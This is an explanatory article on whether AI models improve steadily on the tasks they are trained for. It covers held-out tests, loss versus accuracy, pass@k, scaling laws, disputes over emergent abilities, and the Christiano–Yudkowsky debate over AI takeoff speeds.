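# Do AI systems improve steadily on the tasks they are trained for?

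## What counts as steady improvement on a trained task

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, called parameters, step by step so that some score of the model's output improves. An explicit task has stated inputs and a scoring rule, and training directly optimises the score. Adding two numbers can be an explicit task, and so can writing a short program that passes a set of tests. People often claim that training on such a task reliably brings steady gains on it. Forecasters rely on this claim when they extend a curve of past scores, and it also appears in older arguments about how abruptly AI will advance. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, the researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI development should be continuous because developers will always optimise for something like scientific ability.

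"Steady" improvement can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that the model scores higher after training than before. A stronger one is that equal amounts of additional training raise the score by roughly equal amounts. A third, which matters most to forecasters, is that someone who knew only the early scores could have predicted the later ones within a useful margin.

Improvement can be predictable without being even. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the share of mathematics problems that a language model solved during training, and described the scores with an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly, then fast, then flattens. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) closely matched the scores up to 100,000. Even improvement can also be unpredictable,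 because a score can climb in equal steps until the last measurement and then stop rising.

The evidence also comes from different settings. The cleanest is a single training run, such as the Khatri run, in which researchers test the same model at intervals and only the amount of training changes.

Researchers can also compare separate runs that use progressively more parameters, data or compute, and plot each run's final score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the test problems at the first attempt, and a version with 12 billion solved 28.8%. Each run starts from different random parameters, so chance also affects the curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models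 on a counting task, using 250 random seeds at each size. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others gave a sudden jump.

Successive systems differ in almost everything, including the data, the size, the training method, and often the software around the model during the test. Record scores that rise from year to year are therefore good evidence that the field is getting better scores, but much weaker evidence about what training on the task did.

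### What each stage of training optimises

Large language models usually go through more than one stage of training, and each stage has its own explicit task.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text at large scale, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. AI100, a Stanford project on the state of AI, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I really enjoyed reading your". A good model gives "book" or "article" a higher probability than "coffee" or "bicycle". The training score is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that every token counts equally, whatever its quality or its use for later tasks. Any rise in scores on algebra problems is a by-product of this training, so the claim about explicit tasks does not directly cover it.

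Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same calculation and changes the data. The model learns to imitate worked examples, each a prompt with a good response. It is trained to give high probability to the example's exact tokens, so a correct answer in different words gets no credit for being correct. The Codex results show how much the choice of examples can matter. A general GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the test's programming problems on the first attempt. After further training on public Python code, it solved 28.8%, and after more fine-tuning on correct standalone functions, the kind of program the test requires, it solved 37.7%.

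Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems instead of on worked examples. A program checks each attempt, against a known answer in mathematics or a test suite in programming, and returns a reward of 1 or 0, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the method. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, and each failing one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely (some recipes rescale these weights). If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. Many recipes also subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from an earlier version of itself.

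Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically comes late in training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) places it last, after supervised fine-tuning, and limits it to prompts whose answers a program can check unambiguously. The share of problems solved can be both what this stage trains the model to increase and what people report, which makes it the most direct test of the claim that AI systems improve steadily on the tasks they are trained for.

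### Held-out tests, loss and accuracy

A model can raise its score on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers measure progress with a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems and trained a model on the rest. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each held-out prompt 16 times and averaged the results.

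Those 1,000 prompts are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training examples. A test is out-of-distribution when its problems differ from the training examples in kind, difficulty or domain. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes an image classifier that never saw sofas in training and labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. Tests of a single skill can also include both kinds of problem. Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them at 40. Models with only one layer were perfect at the lengths they had trained on and failed at the longer ones. Whether such a model "improved at addition" depends on which lengths are meant. The in-distribution score is the fair measure of improvement on a trained task, while the score on longer numbers measures transfer.

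The choice between loss and accuracy matters as much. Loss is the error that training minimises. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over tokens, so lower is better. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, usually with no credit for a near miss.

A model's loss can fall gradually while its accuracy barely rises until the end. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that only an exact match counts as correct, and that the model's chance of getting each token right goes from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.51, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.11. The chance of a fully correct answer is the tenth power of the chance per token, so it rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%.

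Loss may not always improve smoothly when accuracy jumps. Zhao and colleagues found tasks on which separate runs fell into a successful cluster and a failing one even when measured by loss. Still, a claim that progress was steady is unclear unless the measure is specified.

### One attempt or many

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a wrong program on one attempt and a correct one on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts.

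For a single problem the relation is simple. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 1%) and makes 100 attempts (k = 100), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

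Chen and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. For three of their sample problems, Codex's chances of success per attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a hundred attempts would almost certainly solve each of the first two and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

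The formula applies to a single problem, not to an average over many. Using Codex's overall 28.8% as p would give a pass@100 of almost 100%, far above the real figure, because p is close to zero on some problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, and Chen and colleagues show that putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. If the true p is 1% and a tester estimates it from 200 attempts, the resulting pass@100 averages about 55% instead of 63%. They instead make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible batches of k attempts, out of the n, that contain at least one success, and on average it equals the true pass@k. The attempts must still be independent and at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who apply the formula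 to the test cases of a single program, as though each test case were a fresh attempt.

The choice of k can determine whether a gain appears. If training raises p on some problem from 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 55 points, but pass@100 rises by less than one point because it was already above 99%. A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. The version of Codex with the extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the test suite to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

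### The same gain, steady or not

For example, one series of scores might be 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and another 20, 20, 21 and 50 per cent. Both rise from 20 to 50, so both satisfy the weakest reading, but only the first rises evenly.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish steady from sudden improvement using two measures from earlier work on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Both start with the difference between the highest and lowest scores, made negative if the highest came first. Linearity divides this by the root mean square of the changes between consecutive scores, which one big change inflates. Breakthroughness divides it by the square root of the median squared change, which one big change barely affects.

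AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, measures a jump between successive systems by how many years of progress it represents at the past rate. In the worked example in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity that had been growing by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the past rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of more than 10 years substantial and one of more than 100 years large.

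| | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20, 20, 21, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 30 points | 30 points |
| Largest step | 10 points | 29 points |
| Linearity | 3 | about 1.8 |
| Breakthroughness | 3 | 30 |
| Discontinuity at the last score, if the scores are a year apart | 0 years | 57 years |

Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. If the third score in the uneven series were 22 instead of 21, breakthroughness would drop from 30 to 15, and on a test the size of HumanEval one point is fewer than two problems. AI Impacts acknowledges a different weakness in its method, which counts no discontinuity when a trend stalls for a century and then all the progress expected over that century happens at once.

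Whether improvement looks steady also depends on the horizontal axis. If scores of 20, 30, 40 and 50 come from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but the average gain per added unit falls by a factor of ten at each step.

The two series also differ in how predictable they are. A forecaster who extends the average step after three scores would correctly predict 50 for the even series, but would predict 21.5 for the other and miss by 28.5 points. Even the even series might not continue its pattern at the fifth score, and it cannot keep its pace for more than five steps past 50, because the scale ends at 100.

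A forecaster has to specify the task, setting and measure, then form an expectation, fit a curve to the scores so far, and allow for stalls and jumps. A reviewer of a reported gain has to check that the score is real, compare it with earlier scores on the benchmark, and find out whether the gain holds on tasks outside the training set.

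## Why training for a task was expected to bring steady gains

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave an influential reason to expect steady gains even before there are scores to forecast from. It discusses "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it, and responds to an argument from human evolution. Humans diverged from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then became far more capable, very fast by the standards of earlier evolution. Some people who expect AI to advance suddenly take this as a sign that intelligence improves in leaps.

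### What evolution selected for and what developers want

Christiano replies that a process that optimises some measure changes continuously on that measure but can change very rapidly on others. His example is natural selection, which favours animals that leave more descendants. The number of descendants a chimpanzee left depended little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture (passing skills on so that each generation builds on the last). Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all of these without doing much for their survival. Once such skills began to help animals leave more descendants, they could improve quickly.

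AI developers want useful systems, so they have probably already made any simple change that would make a system far more useful. Easy improvements therefore do not build up and then arrive all at once. Christiano concluded that "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that never set up a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions of units, but only because the chief executive had ignored an obvious step for years.

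Christiano's claim is about the whole field of AI, so a sudden jump within a single training run is compatible with it. He grants that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters, often starts improving a skill that it had not improved earlier in training. He denies only that the machine-learning community as a whole behaves this way.

### Whether researchers would overlook a simple improvement

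In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo examined the argument and found it plausible but far from convincing. He split it into two claims, giving a rough credence of 50% that there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems. Progress could still be gradual if researchers missed a few such changes, so multiplying the two credences does not give the probability of gradual progress.

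Ngo also considered three explanations of why chimpanzees lack advanced culture and estimated the probability that each is the most important one.

| Explanation | Credence | What a similar pattern in AI would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use to a species with weaker general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could jump once the other skills are good enough |
| Natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Developers who optimise for usefulness would avoid the jump |
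| Cultural skills are too complex for such a species to acquire | 15% | New skills could arrive quickly once their prerequisites exist |

Christiano's argument depends on the middle explanation, and the other two together get 55%. Part of the case for the first explanation comes from experiments by Lewis and Laland on how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of copying lasts about 1/(1 − p) steps on average. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles this from 10 steps to 20, so a small gain in general ability can make culture much more valuable. Ngo supports the middle explanation by noting that language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and that natural selection acts mainly on individuals. He also notes, against it, that altruism faced similar obstacles and evolved anyway.

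Ngo also objects that AI researchers might miss something simple for years. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described the limits of an early kind. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would greatly benefit chimpanzees. Researchers can at least take hints from the human example, although they understand little about how human intelligence works. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replied that the crucial difference is what is being optimised for. Culture did little for fitness in the short run, but it is useful, so people who optimise for usefulness would pursue it. Pursuing it helps only if they can recognise the change that would produce it.

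The history of other technologies supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the base rate of large discontinuities is extremely low and finds no convincing reason to expect them to be more common in AI, though it treats the question as open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger asked why this history should matter. Whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason about science as well as a person, without enormous computing power, is a fact about the physical world. The base rate can't settle that, but it is evidence about how often a field misses a very valuable method and then discovers it in a single step.

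Ngo doubts the comparison for another reason. People design most technologies in detail, but in machine learning they contribute high-level ideas and a training algorithm works out most of the details. They understand the resulting networks poorly, so they can more easily miss an important idea. The effect of finding such an idea late also depends on how it combines with computing power. If performance is compute plus insight, an idea worth 10 points adds 10 whether compute is 10 or 1,000. If performance is compute multiplied by insight, an idea that doubles insight from 1 to 2 adds 10 points when compute is 10 and 1,000 points when compute is 1,000, so the jump is larger if compute has grown before the idea is found.

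Ngo is very uncertain, but his best guess is that AI has moved from something like the additive case towards the multiplicative one, as researchers rely less on problem-specific knowledge. He would therefore compare AI with fields in which a key resource became exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing. If compute doubles every year in the multiplicative example, doubling insight later produces a larger jump in points, but the jump is always worth one year of past growth.

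### Training for each task or relying on generalisation

Developers may know what they want but lack the good feedback or suitable training environment needed to train for it directly. They may instead train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over. Ngo calls this capabilities misspecification and gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example. As with evolution, progress would then be steady on the measure being optimised, but the abilities developers care about might improve in jumps.

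Christiano answers that such mismatches have affected individual optimisers but not the field as a whole. Ngo accepts that this is plausible but expects the problem to grow as systems generalise more widely. He also notes that economic value could rise smoothly anyway, because people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so a system can be valuable before it can do every part of a job.

In 2020 Ngo also distinguished task-based AI from generalisation-based AI. Developers build or train a task-based system specifically for each task it will perform, such as playing Go. A generalisation-based system can take on new tasks with little or no training on them, because it draws on what it learned elsewhere.

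The optimisation argument applies directly to task-based systems, because the score of interest is the one that training improves. It applies only indirectly to generalisation-based systems. Developers can test several models on new tasks and keep the most useful one, which selects for usefulness to some extent, but the training itself optimises something else. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token, and experiments are needed to find out how closely scores on other tasks improve with that prediction.

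### Small changes with large effects

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the argument with Christiano in an online chat, after posting a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects its decisive advances to be abrupt. He conceded that the growth of general ability should look at least somewhat different if developers optimise for it. He still thought the human case was informative, because a modest number of genetic changes to an ape produced a mind that could master many unfamiliar subjects at once. He reasoned that designs with that property exist, whatever natural selection was favouring at the time, and that AI developers might also come across one.

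Christiano had argued in his essay that the prior probability of his own explanation limits how far the human case can shift opinion. Suppose that, if intelligence does not inherently improve in leaps, his explanation has a 20% chance of being true and producing the human jump. The jump is then at least 20% likely without any inherent tendency to leap, so observing it can multiply the odds in favour of such a tendency by at most 1/0.2, or 5. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few contrary cases often deserve a low prior. With a prior of 2% instead of 20%, the limit would be a factor of 50.

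Yudkowsky also denied that small improvements in technology must produce small improvements in results. In a nuclear chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. At a factor of 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, and at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. He expects something similar when AI systems start to improve themselves. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison, because AI has no obvious equivalent of neutron loss and even a weak system can speed up research a little. The chain reaction proves that a smooth change in input can have an abrupt effect, but it does not show that AI research has a similar threshold.

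The two also disagreed about how thoroughly developers search for improvements. Christiano expects large improvements to be common in individual projects but rare at the state of the art, where competitors have already made the easy ones. He also expects enormous spending on every technology relevant to AGI. Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travel, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of spending on military research.

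Christiano pressed for predictions made in advance. He suggested that revenue from the newly released Codex might quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. This gave them little to bet on, and Christiano objected that a view that yields so few predictions should not get credit if progress turns out to be jumpy. They later bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, under a specific definition of winning. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, Yudkowsky thought a win only a little more likely than Christiano did, so neither outcome could be strong evidence for one view over the other.

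### AlphaGo and the choice of measure

They returned most often to AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. AlphaGo is a hard case for Christiano because its developers were plainly optimising for strength at Go.

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overestimated AlphaGo's jump. He proposed plotting Elo ratings against time or research spending, and guessed that the curve would look fine. Before DeepMind, an individual programmer could set the record. One person had written most of Zen, an earlier Go program. Christiano thought that AlphaGo's jump came from replacing an individual with a large laboratory, and that it amounted to a few years of progress. That would be less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial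 discontinuity. However, he admitted that he did not know the history in much detail, and neither of them produced the graph during the exchange. Six days later, Christiano continued the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, and asked whether Yudkowsky would expect neural networks to show up as a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs over time.

Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, are a disputed measure. Under the standard formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one (an expected score of about 91%), and an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one. So when a player's Elo rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that readers raised this objection to a graph showing decades of linear improvement in computer chess. Yudkowsky doubted that Elo still measures the same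 thing far above human level, where only a few programs play one another, and Christiano agreed that it is extremely problematic there.

A deeper objection is that someone can nearly always find a smooth measure after the fact. An analyst can choose the rating scale, the years and the group of programs, and can even include versions that only DeepMind's staff had seen. The essayist Gwern, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, pointed out that Go programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, which picks moves by simulating many continuations, had stopped improving well below the level of human champions. A line drawn through those programs and AlphaGo looks continuous only because DeepMind found a new method. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning a shell game, in which gradualists point to a smooth trend such as language-model prediction error, then expect equally smooth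 progress in abilities even though nobody knows how they relate to that trend.

Christiano answered that he would happily make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or scores on any current benchmark, and that anyone who thought these were the wrong measures could propose others. Choosing the measure before the result is known meets the objection for future cases, but it can't justify a smooth curve that someone chose after AlphaGo had won. Adding research spending to the graph also makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster then has to predict when a large laboratory will enter the field.

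### What would count against each premise

The premise that an optimised measure changes continuously can be tested once someone has named the measure. A large jump would count against the premise if several well-funded teams were already competing to improve that measure. The field must also be defined in advance, because otherwise a defender of the premise could always say that the winning team had worked in an area with little competition. In a November 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games, as a possible counterexample because DeepMind had put substantial effort into its own project in that area. Christiano had given a financial version of the test that September. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it cost, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because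 it had succeeded.

The premise about chimpanzees is also empirical, but almost untestable. Ngo imagines breeding them for cultural skills over a few thousand years and finds it fairly plausible that they would acquire some. If they made no progress until their general abilities had grown, and then improved abruptly, Christiano's explanation would look wrong. The premise also matters less than its place in the debate suggests. It only answers a counterexample, so someone who accepts it still needs other evidence that AI progress will be gradual.

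One premise is that developers find simple improvements promptly. Evidence against it would be repeated discoveries of simple changes that researchers could have made years earlier with the computers of the time, and that brought large gains on tasks many people were already trying to improve.

Christiano also assumes that developers succeed in optimising for usefulness itself. That assumption would be wrong if scores on every trained task rose steadily while performance on the work people wanted stayed flat and then jumped.

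## Forecasting task scores from pretraining

Pretraining optimises only next-token prediction, so better scores on question answering, translation or arithmetic are by-products. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how far the loss will fall and how each task score will change as the loss falls.

### How the loss falls

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out text follows a power law. Multiplying the parameters, the data or the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, as long as the other two are not in short supply. For N parameters, the fit was

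**L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076**

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, most of them larger, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and reached a different conclusion about how to spend compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's fits implied about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's implied about 3.2 times as much of each. The formula that Hoffmann's team made popular, with D for the number of training tokens, is

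**L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

Here A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

These formulas predict the average loss well. Kaplan's trends held over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, and the early part of a training run roughly predicted the loss much later in the same run. The loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia, differed from the training loss by a roughly constant amount as both fell. Hoffmann's team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

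On pretraining's explicit task, the claim of steady gains is well supported if "steady" means that multiplying compute by a given factor lowers the loss by the same percentage each time. Further gains take very large increases in compute. Kaplan's exponent for compute is about 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) the compute.

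Forecasters can still get the loss wrong if they fit the formula to badly run experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the fit on models of up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no law. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a few poorly tuned small runs can hide a regular trend.

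Extrapolating far beyond the data is even harder. The same team made several independent estimates, each from 128 small runs, and the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out. There, the forecast depends mostly on E, which is hard to estimate until the curve begins to level off.

### Which task scores follow the loss

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on adding long numbers. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0.5, the model would have learned a lot of arithmetic, but its average loss would fall by 0.00045, which is too little to notice.

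In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often task scores follow the loss, using 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested in 2024. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks (39%), rising along a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, scores got worse as the loss improved (inverse scaling), and on others they changed direction (nonmonotonic). Some showed a trend with a lot of scatter (noisy), and some showed no trend (trendless). On the rest (breakthrough), scores followed an S-shaped curve. An analyst can fit such a curve well once the scores have risen, but the flat stretch before then gives almost no information about when the rise will start or how high it will go.

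Lourie and colleagues blame the data, the task and the experimental setup. The data includes the text on which researchers measure the loss, which must be the same when they compare models trained on different text. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on a collection of web text called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. The task matters too, since on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two training collections gave the same curve when they measured the loss on C4.

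To see how the experimental setup affects trends, they compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had used some of the same tasks and training text. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's, which differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to follow no trend in Magnusson's results, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster who saw only one set of results could easily have attributed to the task a pattern that came from the experiment.

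The 39% figure describes one set of models on one set of well-known tests, so it is not the chance that a forecast will work on some new task. Lourie and colleagues expect that better measurement might raise it. We can learn little from it about explicit tasks, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a smooth loss curve means every test score will be smooth as well.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

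Researchers had been arguing about breakthroughs since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the scores of smaller models. In their graphs, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

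Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In the earlier ten-token example, accuracy likewise jumped while the loss fell gradually. If a model gets each token of a 20-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^20.

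| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two errors per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer but adds 46 points.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has about a 31% chance of getting every problem wrong on a 100-problem test. At 0.70, the test would need more than a thousand problems for the model to average one correct answer. The model would probably score zero on the 100-problem test, even though its true success rate was slightly above zero and rising.

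Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual progress look sudden. A model usually gets full credit if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and no credit otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 0.34 to 0.30, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

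Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers jumped as the models got larger when answers were four or five digits long. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, and the jump disappeared. When they kept the original scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

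Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at published claims about BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. For one family of models, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. They also produced jumps deliberately, using image-processing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as a success only if its error was below a chosen threshold, the success rate rose sharply with size.

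This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, and did so in many of the published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only approximate, because a model's errors on different tokens are not independent. They also say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

A jump in exact-match scores can also matter to users, since a program with one wrong token may not run. Knowing that per-token accuracy rises smoothly does not make the exact-match score easy to forecast. If a forecaster expects per-token accuracy to reach 95% and it reaches 93%, the share of correct 20-token answers will be 23% instead of 36%.

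### Jumps that a different metric does not remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) measured performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at intermediate points in training. It used three measures: accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score. All three improved markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain threshold. All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain this late improvement, because the last two measures give credit for partial progress.

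Exact-match scoring also does not fully explain the split Zhao and colleagues found between successful and failing runs. The split remained in their addition models when they measured the highest loss on any single answer token, which changes smoothly whenever the loss on each token does.

Some tasks may also be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve an artificial retrieval problem of a given difficulty. Changing the metric would not remove this limit. Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss hardly depends on the number of layers when the parameter count stays the same, so a forecaster who watched only the loss might not anticipate such a limit. It is unclear how many ordinary tasks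 resemble this one.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the metric explanation inadequate for further tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticises the breakthroughness formula, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the formula divides the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10, giving 8.5. This is below the threshold for counting as emergent, although the last step is 70 points.

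The way a task is scored explains many of the jumps on tasks with long exact answers, and some on multiple-choice tests. It does not explain the jump on MMLU, where the probability of the right answer also stays flat at first. Abrupt changes can also occur within a single training run, for other reasons.

### Training every model on the task first

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave 56 base models the same training on a task before testing them on it. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems.

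Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that had used the same pretraining compute. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning for GSM8K. Afterwards they found no significant difference between newer and older models. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, often rising from chance by ten points or more.

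The likely reason is that developers of the newer models had already put similar material into pretraining. Most of these developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. When they fine-tuned some of the older models but not others, a gap of about the same size appeared, and it disappeared once they fine-tuned both groups.

They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers normally compare the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each possible answer, and the newer models had no advantage in this format. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. Switching MMLU to the first format removed the gap there. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they did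 not necessarily know more.

To study emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a curve that stays at chance up to a threshold and then rises with the logarithm of pretraining compute, C:

**accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c)**

Here α is the slope and c is the threshold, on a logarithmic scale. For older models without extra training, the threshold on MMLU was around 10^22 FLOPs (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the models trained on 64,000 examples of the task, the threshold was around 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 17 times lower and the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

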